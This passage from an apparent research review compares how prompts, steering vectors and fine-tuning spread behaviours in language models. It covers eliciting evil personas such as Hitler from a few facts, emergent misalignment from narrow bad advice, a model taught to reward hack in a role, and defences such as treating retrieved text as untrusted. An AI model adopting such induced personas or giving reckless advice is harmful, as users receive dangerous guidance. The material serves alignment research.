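The number of examples needed to produce a persona varied a great deal. Berczi and colleagues also used facts about the Terminator, a film character who is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995, and included one of the two years with each question. With 1984, a single example made GPT-4.1 answer as the evil version about 44% of the time, and more examples raised this to between 70% and 79%. With 1995, the rate stayed between 2% and 8%, so the year clearly contributed to the effect. The example and the year together may have been enough to identify the character.

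Llama needed 32 examples to give about 30% evil answers as the Terminator, although it had taken on the Hitler identity more readily than GPT-4.1, which levelled off at about 90%. Neither model was more suggestible overall. The relevant prior seems to depend on both the persona and the model, and may reflect how much the model learned about the character and how it was trained to treat it.

Berczi and colleagues based their experiment on an earlier study of fine-tuning and used its datasets. Thirty-two examples about the US presidents Lincoln, Roosevelt and Washington produced answers in character 40% to 60% of the time. Three other datasets, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, had essentially no effect with up to 90 examples.

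One hypothesis is that a prompt can bring out a persona only if the model already knows it as a coherent character. A handful of biographical facts can single out one famous person, while a list of birds doesn't point to anyone in particular. This is plausible, but so far the only measure of how well a model "knows" a persona is whether the experiment worked. A better test would estimate that knowledge beforehand, for example from how well the model can describe the character, and use it to predict how many examples the prompt will need.

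Berczi and colleagues also changed the prior deliberately by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 90 of the Hitler facts, then tried to undo the effect with ordinary assistant answers in the prompt. After two passes of fine-tuning, the model identified as Hitler in 71% of its answers, and the assistant answers in the prompt recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, the tendency was much stronger, with the model identifying as Hitler in 99% of its answers, so the same examples recovered only 14%.

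A counterexample in the wrong format can strengthen the behaviour it is meant to counter. In the models with only one or two passes of fine-tuning, the first four to eight assistant answers made the Hitler identity more common, even though each answer started from the fact that the speaker was an AI. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format, which resembled the training data, affected the models before the content of the answers did. In their model with a trained-in marker, assistant answers with the marker lowered the Hitler identity from 60% to zero, while similar answers without the marker raised it to 72%.

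### The same advice as demonstrations and as documents

A prompt may contain harmful text that isn't meant to show the model how to behave, such as a web page full of bad financial advice retrieved by a search tool. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, a separate group (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text has the same effect as an example of the model's own behaviour.

Liu and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, about either money or extreme sports, in two formats. As *demonstrations*, each piece of advice followed the user's question that had prompted it, and the prompt ended with a new question and a space for the response. As *documents*, the same advice appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without the users' questions. The model then answered 64 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each answer, and an answer counted as misaligned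 if it was coherent and scored below 30 for alignment. They repeated this with ten different sets of eight for each subject.

| Advice in the prompt | Questions | As demonstrations | As documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | All 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Extreme sports | All 64 | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Financial | 35 unrelated questions | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Extreme sports | 35 unrelated questions | 31.4% | 1.4% |

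The last two rows matter most for overgeneralization. Some of the 64 questions concerned money or danger, so bad advice on those could come from the model applying the examples to a similar subject. Liu and colleagues removed every question about money, physical risk, medicine, crime or people in acute distress, and the rate hardly changed. When asked about loneliness after moving abroad, for example, the model that had seen demonstrations advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home, while the model that had seen documents suggested learning a few phrases and building a community.

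The difference appeared in all ten sets for both subjects, although its size varied from 11 to 44 points. Human raters who didn't know which condition an answer came from found nearly the same rates as the judge. Demonstrations of false beliefs also had an effect, even without harmful advice. They gave 17.2% misaligned answers, compared with 0.8% when the beliefs were presented as documents. Bad medical advice had a much weaker effect, with about 5% of answers misaligned when it was presented as demonstrations.

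Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, so Liu and colleagues also changed the presentation step by step. This table uses one set of eight financial answers.

| Presentation | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers, described as examples of what not to do | 0% |
| Questions and answers, described as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Record of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
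| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Record of an assistant's answers, with a request to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same way | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer format had almost no effect when the prompt presented the answers as someone else's or as mistakes. The effect depended on whether the prompt presented them as behaviour for the model to continue. The request to continue didn't produce misaligned answers by itself, since the model gave none when the documents contained sensible advice of the same length. The prompt's wording may have mattered in the same way in Sun and colleagues' priming experiment.

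The rows with an explicit request are weaker evidence of overgeneralization than the row for demonstrations. The request asked the model to keep the style, attitude and decision rule of the earlier answers, so a model that gave reckless advice on new subjects was following its instructions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that instruction following would predict these results. The demonstrations contained no such request, but the model still continued the behaviour on unrelated subjects in about a third of its answers.

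For a developer, the source of the text can matter as much as its content. When the system prompt instead told Gemini to treat the text as untrusted evidence, the rate of misaligned answers in the financial version of this test fell from 53.3% to zero, even though the user's message still asked the model to continue the pattern. Liu and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to get around that instruction.

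### Differences between models

Gemini was unusually susceptible. Liu and colleagues ran smaller versions of the test on other models and found a much narrower gap between demonstrations and documents, or none.

| Model | Advice or beliefs | As demonstrations | As documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | Financial | 10.9% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2% | 0% |
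| Kimi K2.5 | Financial | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 | Both | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row come from a screening test with 32 answers per condition. If a model gave misaligned answers 6.2% of the time, as Kimi did after false beliefs, about one in eight samples of 32 would contain none. The test therefore rules out an effect as large as Gemini's in these three models but could have missed a small one. Claude Opus 4.8 also judged its own answers. A set of open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap even with up to 128 examples, because most of them refused or became incoherent.

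The apparent author of the text also affected Grok more than Gemini. In one experiment, the bad financial advice appeared either as the assistant's own earlier answers or as the output of a software tool, and the user then asked the model to continue in the same way. Gemini gave misaligned answers 52.4% of the time when the advice appeared as its own answers and 44.8% when it appeared as tool output. For Grok, the rates were 35.2% and 1.0%.

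More examples didn't always have a larger effect. With financial demonstrations, 40.6% of Gemini's coherent answers were misaligned after two examples and 39.7% after eight, but only 7.8% after 64. False beliefs had little effect with fewer than four examples; the rate was 3.3% after two and 16.1% after four. Each series used only one set of examples, so the decline could be due to the particular examples Liu and colleagues added later. But refusals became more common in the longer prompts, plausibly because 64 pieces of reckless advice look more like an attack than two do. The Hitler facts are individually harmless, which may be why adding more of them kept strengthening the persona.

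### Continuing a role

These results suggest that a model takes both a rule that connects questions to answers and an idea of who is giving the answers from the examples in a prompt. The 2025 paper *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* describes the second part as inference about the process that produced the text, and argues that the model then acts on a persona consistent with the behaviour it has seen. This explains why the same bad advice had so little effect as a document. Someone else wrote the document, so the advice is weak evidence of how the model itself should answer.

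A single earlier answer from the model can act as an example, even when the user didn't intend to give one. In a conversation from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a user asked Qwen3 how to call a function inside another function, and the model wrote a long tutorial. When the user then asked it to reflect on its response, it wrote another tutorial in the same style. This is only one conversation, chosen to illustrate the problem.

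A model that answers as Hitler may only be playing a part. In a comment on the post, Berczi wrote that models infer from the questions and answers which persona the user wants, and largely role-play it. Early experiments suggested to the group that fine-tuning produces deeper personas. The distinction matters more to a developer who wants to remove the persona than to someone who receives the harmful answer, because a role that exists only in the prompt disappears when the prompt is removed.

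*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested whether a persona changes which statements Llama 3.3 70B represents as true, as well as what it writes. It used a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. The personas were historical figures, and the study compared false claims that the figure would have believed with other false claims. The claims that fitted the persona moved further towards "true" than the others, which should not happen if the persona affects only the model's output. The gap was 0.46 with 32 examples in the prompt, 0.86 with a system prompt that assigned the persona and 0.93 with fine-tuning.

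The examples therefore changed more than the wording of the answers, but their effect was only about half that of fine-tuning. The system prompt's effect was close to that of fine-tuning without changing any weights, so being in a prompt can't be the only reason the examples had a weaker effect. The examples conveyed indirectly what the system prompt stated outright. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference in Gemini, which gave misaligned answers 68.8% of the time after a short description of a reckless persona and 41.4% of the time after eight financial demonstrations.

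## How the three interventions differ

The six cases used different models, behaviours and tests, so they can only be compared roughly. The last column of the table shows how far the model already had the behaviour before it received the example.

| Intervention | What counted as the example | What spread | What stayed narrow | Side behaviours | Already in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with a contrast pair | Two short prompts, such as "weddings" and a blank space | The topic, mood or wording of the pair | Predictions on unrelated text, in the wedding case | Less fluent and less relevant text with "Love" minus "Hate" | Yes |
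| Optimised steering vector | One piece of harmful code, plus a vector against refusals | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Talk of code and hacking, until the strength was high | Incoherence, and stereotypes that came mostly from the vector against refusals | Probably, as a general idea of bad behaviour |
| Fine-tuning on a sentence | One odd text, repeated 20 to 40 times | One word, to other questions on its theme | Questions on other themes, mostly | Hardly measured | The word, but not the claim about it |
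| Fine-tuning on a refusal | One question and refusal, repeated ten times | Refusals of harmful requests on other subjects | Ordinary tasks, mostly | Possible over-refusal, which nobody tested | Yes, before the damage |
| Reinforcement learning | One maths problem and its answer | Better scores in mathematics and some other subjects | Gibberish in solutions to the training problem | Lower scores on some reasoning tests | Largely |
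| Few-shot prompting | Facts about Hitler's life, or reckless advice | A persona or attitude, on unrelated questions | Many questions about AI and society | A shift in which statements the model represents as true | Yes, for famous characters |

In five of the six rows, the model could already produce the behaviour or something close to it. The exception is the odd sentence, which made a claim that was new to the model. In that case, mainly a single word spread.

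None of the six cases tests all three interventions on the same example, so a difference between two rows could come from the intervention, the behaviour or the model. Some experiments compare two interventions. Sun and colleagues put their odd texts into prompts as well as training data. Cao and colleagues used the same 6,000 coding examples for fine-tuning and for steering vectors, but didn't try them in a prompt.

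### Adding up steering and examples

Bigelow and colleagues applied steering and few-shot prompting to the same model at the same time and described the results with a single formula. It gives the *log odds* that the model will answer as a certain persona. If the probability is *P*, the odds are *P*/(1 − *P*), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, while 5% is about −3 and 95% is about +3. The formula is

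log odds = *b* + *a*α + γ*N*¹⁻ᵈ

Here *b* is the log odds before any intervention, which is the prior. The steering strength is α, and *a* is how much each unit of it adds. *N* is the number of examples in the prompt, and γ sets how much evidence they provide. The discount *d* lies between 0 and 1 and makes each new example count for less than the one before. (Bigelow and colleagues write the discount as α, so their exponent is 1 − α.)

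The sum comes from taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. Earlier studies had found that a model's predictions improve more slowly than in proportion to the number of examples, *N*. If the *n*th example contributes *An*⁻ᵈ to the evidence, the total after *N* examples is roughly *AN*¹⁻ᵈ/(1 − *d*), which gives the last term of the formula. The steering term depends on the assumption that the model represents the persona as a direction in its activations, so that pushing in that direction adds the same log odds whatever the prompt contains.

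Made-up numbers can illustrate how steering reduces the number of examples needed. Suppose *b* = −6, *a* = 3, γ = 1.5 and *d* = 0.5, so the examples contribute 1.5√*N*.

| Steering strength | Log odds with no examples | Probability with no examples | Examples needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −9 | 0.01% | 36 |
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | 16 |
| 0.5 | −4.5 | 1.1% | 9 |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

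Without steering, the examples have to contribute 6, which takes 16 of them (1.5 × √16 = 6). A steering strength of 1 contributes 3, so the examples have to contribute only the other 3, which takes four of them (1.5 × √4 = 3). At that strength, the unprompted model would show the persona in fewer than 5% of its answers, so someone who looked only at those answers might think that steering had done little.

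The formula also explains how steady increases in log odds can produce a sudden change in probability. From a starting probability of 0.25%, adding 3 to the log odds gives 4.7%, adding another 3 gives 50%, and a third addition gives 95%. The sharp threshold that Cao and colleagues describe in their steering results may just be the steep part of this ordinary S-shaped curve. Their rates of harmful answers at strengths of 1, 2 and 2.5 correspond to log odds of about −5.7, −2.4 and −0.5, a nearly constant rise of 3.4 to 3.7 per unit of strength. This is a rough check, because the lowest rate comes from one answer in 313.

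Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They asked the model whether it would make certain statements, and before each question they put up to 128 similar ones with the answers a particular persona would give. The five main personas included a psychopath and a moral nihilist. The researchers fitted *a*, *b*, γ and *d* to part of the results and predicted the average answers at steering strengths they had left out, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and measured probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples it took for the persona to become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

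The fit was similar for Qwen and Gemma models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. It was just as good for a Llama model with 70 billion, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. For traits that the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87. In a test without personas, where the model had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news, the correlation was 0.96.

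These correlations are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. Many of the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart, so the fit usually included strengths close to the one left out. The formula fits averages better than individual answers, and works only at moderate strengths. With very strong steering, the answers approached an even split between yes and no, however many examples the prompt contained. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

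Nearly all the tests also had yes-or-no answers, and the formula compares only two possibilities, the persona and everything else. A French refusal of the lock question from the beginning of the report would be evidence for at least four rules. The formula could predict how many examples it takes before a model starts refusing, but not whether the model will refuse to help with crimes, to answer questions about locks or to answer anything in French. The formula also doesn't cover fine-tuning.

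### The same facts in a prompt and in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of statements with putting the same statements in its prompt. In both cases, they tested the model on conclusions that followed from the statements but weren't among them.

One set described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called "A Journey Through Time". For the celebrities in the test, every training sentence gave the name before the description, but the test gave the description and asked for the name. With the training sentences in its prompt, the model got nearly every answer right. After fine-tuning on them, it got almost none right, which is worse than guessing. The training data also included other celebrities whose descriptions sometimes came before their names, and the fine-tuned model always answered with one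 of those names, whatever the description. It had learned which names come after descriptions, but not who each description was about.

Prompts had a smaller advantage for comparisons between nonsense words. The model learned that "femp" are more dangerous than "glon" and had to infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. The nonsense words themselves may have made the prompt harder to use, since replacing the celebrities' names with made-up words also lowered accuracy with prompts.

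In another test, the model had to complete syllogisms, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than guessing, and prompts did much better still. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word association is enough for some syllogisms, because a model that has often seen two words linked to a third may link them to each other. Such associations give the wrong answer for most forms of syllogism.

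There were several exceptions:

- Fine-tuning could reverse some statements when they belonged to a larger body of knowledge. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings has an extra clue that an eagle is a bird.
- When the data gave only one fact about a category, which was the larger category it belonged to, prompts were hardly better than fine-tuning.
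- With a smaller version of Gemini, fine-tuning did better than prompts on some tests, including syllogisms.

Most of these datasets contained hundreds or thousands of items, but one experiment used only a few to teach the model an invented procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions. Prompts generally worked better than fine-tuning when there were few examples. Adding more examples to the prompt made little difference, while fine-tuning kept improving. The fine-tuning results are preliminary because they come from only three training sets of each size.

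Fine-tuning seems able to close the gap. Lampinen and colleagues also gave the model the statements in a prompt, had it generate what followed from them, and then trained it on those conclusions as well. Fine-tuning on the expanded data often matched or beat the original prompts. A designer with one example could similarly prompt the model to list what the example implies, check the list and train on the correct items. Without the check, the model would fill in the missing cases from its own prior.

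### Why fine-tuning can also spread too far

In emergent misalignment, unlike in these results, the effects of fine-tuning spread much further than anyone intended. The difference plausibly comes from what the model has to learn to fit the training data. Learning to write a description after a name doesn't teach the model to write the name after the description. But a general tendency towards bad advice helps the model fit every piece of bad advice in the training data, and it also affects the model's answers to other questions.

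*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models learn the general tendency when a narrow one would also fit the data. In their forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo and Turner describe fine-tuning a model on 6,000 pieces of bad medical advice. Afterwards, it gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

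Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data didn't keep the behaviour within medicine. The model became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. When the bad advice was diluted enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They succeeded by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere:

loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ · *D*(original, fine-tuned) on other subjects

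*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in Zhang and colleagues' search for a refusal, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller λ, the model could also appear narrowly misaligned. But general misalignment came back when Soligo and Turner scaled up what training had added, so the model had still learned the general tendency and training had only suppressed it.

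They then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways. The general solution fitted the medical data better with a smaller change to the model, which they call efficiency. It was also more stable, since random noise in the trained parameters damaged its fit less. Finally, when they removed the penalty and continued training a narrowly misaligned model, it became generally misaligned.

A commenter on the post pointed out that an extra penalty usually makes a model fit its main training data less well, so the narrow solution's worse fit isn't surprising. The third comparison is better evidence because ordinary training moved away from a narrow solution that was already available.

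Turner suggested one reason why the general solution fits better. A narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and training penalises confident mistakes heavily. For example, if a general model gives each bad answer in the medical data a probability of 0.5, its average loss, −log *P*, is 0.69. A narrow model might give 19 out of 20 bad answers a higher probability, 0.6, but misclassify one question in 20 as non-medical and give its bad answer a probability of 0.0001. The narrow model's average loss would be higher, at 0.95.

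Another commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions. Someone replied that a pain in the jaw might be a medical or a dental problem, so even a good model would hedge slightly. If this hedging is the cause, a narrowly trained model should be less confident in its bad advice on questions that are less clearly medical. Nobody had tested this prediction at the time.

Soligo and Turner also learned a narrow solution without the penalty, by training repeatedly on a very small set of different samples. About four samples worked for the smallest version of *LoRA*, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. An add-on about 32 times as large needed between 15 and 25. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin, a spurious condition much like the French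 in the lock example.

This kind of training doesn't always produce general misalignment either. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect was due to a difference in response length. When the responses had similar lengths, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the model. Anyone who repairs a model with a few examples should therefore check whether the repair depends on something as superficial as length.

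The proof by Awasthi and colleagues gives a more general reason to expect spread from small training sets, because its guarantee is strongest with few examples. The guarantee depends on the direction of weight change that affects other outputs least, and more examples add directions that may have little effect elsewhere. In their experiments on simple models, the similarity between two inputs didn't predict how much training on one would change the output for the other. If language models behave the same way, a designer can't rule out side behaviours just because a test question looks nothing like the example.

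### Predicting the spread

The amount of spread may still be predictable from measurements. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then tested them on others. They varied the learning rate, amount of data, length of training and several other settings. For each pair of subjects, the two rates of bad behaviour fell close to a single line, even for models from different families.

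The line appears after converting each rate into a position *z* on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives *z* = 0, 84% gives *z* = 1 and 16% gives *z* = −1. The relationship is then

*z* on the other subject = *c* + β × *z* on the training subject

The slope β measures how quickly the behaviour spreads to the other subject as the model learns it. With made-up values of *c* = −0.8 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 21% of home-repair questions. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to 38%.

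These lines explained at least 90% of the variation for 14 pairs of subjects. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, explaining a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy.

Most training settings moved a model along its line without changing the slope much. Training for less time reduced the spread mainly because the model also learned less of the behaviour on the training subject. The choice of layers to train changed the slope more. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last layers gave a lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons for unsafe answers. But sycophancy spread to other subjects almost completely whichever layers they trained.

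Steering didn't show the same pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues steered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 at different layers, using vectors made from a fine-tuned model's activations on unsafe and safe answers. Steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, but the slope neither rose nor fell consistently with depth. This suggests that a good layer for steering isn't necessarily a good layer for limiting how far the effects of fine-tuning spread, though the evidence comes from one model and the slopes were noisy at layers where steering had little effect.

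The context of the training examples matters as well as the layers. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has a default persona, the assistant it presents without special instructions, that influences its behaviour in every context. Training in a context that brings out the default persona should change behaviour everywhere, while training in an unusual role should have a more local effect.

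To test this, they fine-tuned two models on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins. Each model learned each behaviour under 15 different system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. They measured how narrow the learned behaviour was by subtracting its average rate under other system prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from those of the default persona.

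Behaviours learned under prompts farther from the default spread less to other prompts. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the default and how narrowly the behaviour was confined to that prompt averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the goblin behaviour appeared under many other prompts when it was learned under "You are a helpful assistant", but mostly stayed confined to the original prompt when it was learned under some more distinctive ones.

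Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They trained a model in the role of a playful mentor to respond to ordinary web text as the default assistant would. They then taught it in the same role to *reward hack*, or pass a test without doing the task properly. Without the first round of training, its rate of reward hacking was 18.5 percentage points higher in that role than under other prompts, but with it there was almost no difference.

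A penalty like the one in Soligo and Turner's experiment helped confine a behaviour to the prompt used to train it. During training, the penalty discouraged changes to the model's answers when there was no system prompt. In Qwen3-4B, it reduced the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the distance is only a relative guide. It can suggest which of two system prompts will keep a behaviour more local, but not how often the behaviour will appear elsewhere. They tested only fixed system prompts, though a context can also come from a long conversation or a document.

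In one of their smaller experiments, a written instruction reversed most, but not all, of the effect of fine-tuning. Without a system prompt, the fine-tuned model accepted every harmful request in the test. With an instruction to refuse such requests, it accepted 26.2%, while the original model with the same instruction accepted none.

### Too small to memorise, or a strong prior?

Betley and Dunefsky suggested that a steering vector generalises from one example because it has too few adjustable numbers to memorise that example. Soligo and Turner's results with very small training sets offer some support for this. The smallest add-on sometimes became generally misaligned after training on only five different samples, while the larger one could still learn a narrow solution from 15 or more, perhaps because it had more adjustable numbers in which to store the individual samples.

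But a small vector can also hold a narrow rule. One of the narrow solutions Soligo and Turner trained with the penalty was a single steering vector. It made the model give bad medical advice but left its answers to general questions aligned, even though it was applied to every question, so its small size can't have forced it to be general. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the size of a LoRA add-on made little difference to how far unsafe behaviour spread.

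A small vector can also fail to generalise. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a vector of 2,048 numbers on 48,000 examples of a numerical prediction task. The vector explained about 39% of the variation on new inputs of the same kind, but failed on inputs unlike those in training, where a model with trained weights did better. The vector was far too small to memorise all the training examples, so it must have learned some pattern, but one too limited for unfamiliar inputs.

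Size also can't explain which general rule a vector learns. A vector with no room for the exact text of a harmful program could still encode "write code", "attack servers" or "harm people". The prior could explain this if the model already represents some of these ideas more readily than others. In a 2025 talk with the same title as their paper, Soligo and colleagues reported that misalignment vectors from models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and extreme sports had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.8. They also found that, for a change of the same size, the general solution affected the model's predictions of ordinary training text more than the narrow one did. Both results fit the idea that training activates a concept the model had already learned.

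This explanation risks being circular, because whenever a behaviour spreads, one can conclude afterwards that the prior must have favoured it. In the talk, Soligo and colleagues warned that their measures of stability, efficiency and influence lacked a strong theoretical basis and that they hadn't tested whether the measures could predict how a model would generalise. The distance in Zhao and colleagues' experiment is more convincing in this respect, because they measured it before training and it predicted the spread.

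On this evidence, the prior probably affects generalisation more than the small number of adjustable values does. Having few adjustable values makes an example harder to memorise, which may matter most when there is only one, but the prior strongly influences what the model learns instead. A good test would use one example of a rule that the model has no reason to favour, such as the formatting rules in *What Can We Actually Steer?* If the number of values matters more, an optimised steering vector should generalise such a rule as well as it generalises misalignment. Steering often fails on those rules, which suggests that the prior matters more, but a test with a single example would be more direct.

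## How many examples a behaviour needs

Examples have to elicit a behaviour and show the model when not to use it. One example is often enough to elicit a behaviour the model already has, as in the repair with a single refusal, but not to show the model when not to use it.

### Counting accidental features

Adding examples can quickly reduce the number of irrelevant features, such as language, tone or length, that are the same in every example. Any feature that all the examples share could become a hidden condition on the behaviour. If every refusal is in French, for instance, the model could learn to refuse only in French.

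Suppose also that each feature varies like a coin toss. Whatever value the first example has, each of the other *N* − 1 examples matches it half the time, so all *N* match with probability 1/2ᴺ⁻¹. The expected number of shared features is therefore

*m* / 2ᴺ⁻¹

The table uses *m* = 1,000. In the last column, each feature has its usual value in 90% of the examples, instead of being set by a fair coin.

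| Number of examples | Features still shared, fair coin | Features still shared, 90% coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 62.5 | 590 |
| 11 | about 1 | 314 |
| 18 | 0.008 | 150 |

With a fair coin, 11 examples leave about one accidental feature, and 18 leave less than a 1% chance of any. The number of features hardly matters, since a million would take only ten more examples than a thousand, but how much the examples vary matters far more. With the lopsided coin, it takes 66 examples to bring the expected number of accidental features below one. If a designer writes all the examples in one afternoon, their features probably vary more like the lopsided coin than the fair one.

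Adding more examples does not remove a feature that the designer never varies, just as averaging over contrast pairs does not. Response length is easy to overlook, and it accounted for much of the apparent repair in *An Emergent Mirage*. Format could be another such feature. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rewrote the prompts in three training sets into different formats without changing their content, and this alone greatly affected how well the data produced emergent misalignment.

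Features also tend to occur together. A question in French, for example, is more likely to mention French towns, euros and kilometres. If the 1,000 features formed ten groups of 100 that always varied together, 11 examples would still have about one shared feature on average. But about 99% of such training sets would have no shared features, and most of the rest would have 100.

The count also leaves out the model's prior. The model may still favour a wrong rule that fits the examples, or one that some of them contradict, as GPT-3 seems to have done with punctuation.

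### Examples of where to stop

Rules such as "refuse everything" and "refuse anything that may help a crime, and anything in French" fit all the refusals, however varied they are. Only examples of normal answers can rule them out.

The formula also applies to the answered questions. They can't rule out an extra trigger such as French if none of the *N* questions has it, because they then all share the opposite value. With 1,000 features, each set by a fair coin flip, 11 refusals and 11 normal answers would leave about one hidden condition and about one extra trigger.

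Four carefully chosen examples could in principle work as well. Two should be refused requests that differ from each other in every irrelevant way. The other two should be *near misses*, harmless requests that each resemble one of the refused requests as closely as possible.

| Request | Response | Rules that no longer fit |
|---|---|---|
| In French, how to pick a lock | Refuse | Never refuse |
| In French, how to choose a lock for a front door | Answer | Refuse everything; refuse anything in French; refuse anything about locks |
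| In English, how to forge a prescription | Refuse | Refuse only questions about picking locks; refuse only in French |
| In English, how to read a prescription | Answer | Refuse crimes and anything in English; refuse crimes and anything about prescriptions |

A designer can write the near misses without listing the irrelevant features, because copying a refused request and changing only its purpose keeps those features, including any the designer hasn't thought of. The two refusals are harder to choose because they should differ in these features, and the designer can reverse only the ones that come to mind.

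Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, provide evidence that chosen counterexamples work better than random ones. They fine-tuned models on harmful code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, and mixed in harmless questions with good answers. To choose these, they measured the average loss per token, −log *P*, that an aligned model and several misaligned models gave to each good answer. The score was

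*s* = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / aligned loss

apart from a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. If the aligned model's loss is 1.0 and the misaligned models' average is 1.5, the score is 0.5. If the misaligned average is 1.05, the score is only 0.05. A high score therefore marks an answer on which the two kinds of model disagree, which is also what makes a good disambiguation test. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had trained on the harmful dataset under test.

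Randomly chosen answers reduced emergent misalignment only moderately and made the models less coherent, especially when many were used. High-scoring answers prevented more of the misalignment, left the models more coherent, and still let them learn the narrow behaviour. However, many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, and training on those made the models reply incoherently to general questions, so Kaczér and colleagues removed them. Penalising departures from the original model also prevented emergent misalignment, but it kept the models from learning the narrow behaviour and made an unfamiliar arithmetic task harder to learn.

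Counterexamples can also put the boundary in the wrong place. In the recipe experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, all the poisonous recipes contained fish, and the data had no near misses, meaning harmless recipes with fish. The model also gave misaligned answers to two sea-themed questions besides the one about a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time when asked about making quick money in the maritime industry and 1.4% of the time when asked about a seafood dinner party.

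Counterexamples that look nothing like the harmful data can hide a behaviour almost completely from ordinary tests. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, this happened even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But 25% of GPT-4o's answers were still misaligned when the prompt asked for a Python string, apparently because the model had learned to tell code from chat.

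This seems to conflict with Soligo and Turner's experiments, where good advice on other subjects did not stop the effects of bad medical advice from spreading. Format may explain the difference. Code looks different from chat, so the model can easily separate them, while medical questions look much like other requests for advice. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving both datasets the same format.

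### Variety and repetition

A designer with few examples can train on them many times. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that this works very well for teaching a model to reason at length. They trained Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. For the same total number of updates, 16 passes over 3,200 solutions gave a score of 34.0% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while one pass over 51,200 solutions gave 11.5%.

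Much of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers within the length limit. They finished only 24% after one training pass and about 89% after 32. Whether the solutions were correct hardly mattered. After 16 passes, a model trained on solutions with wrong final answers scored 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 23.4% for one trained on correct solutions. As with the wind problem, training seems to have taught the models a way of working more than the content of the examples.

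Scores stopped rising once a model could predict nearly every token of its training data, which gives developers a practical signal to stop training. After that point, the smallest model's average score fell sharply, from 29.1% after 8 passes to 12.4% after 128. All these tests measured reasoning where the designer wanted it, so they can't show whether repetition also makes a behaviour appear where it isn't wanted.

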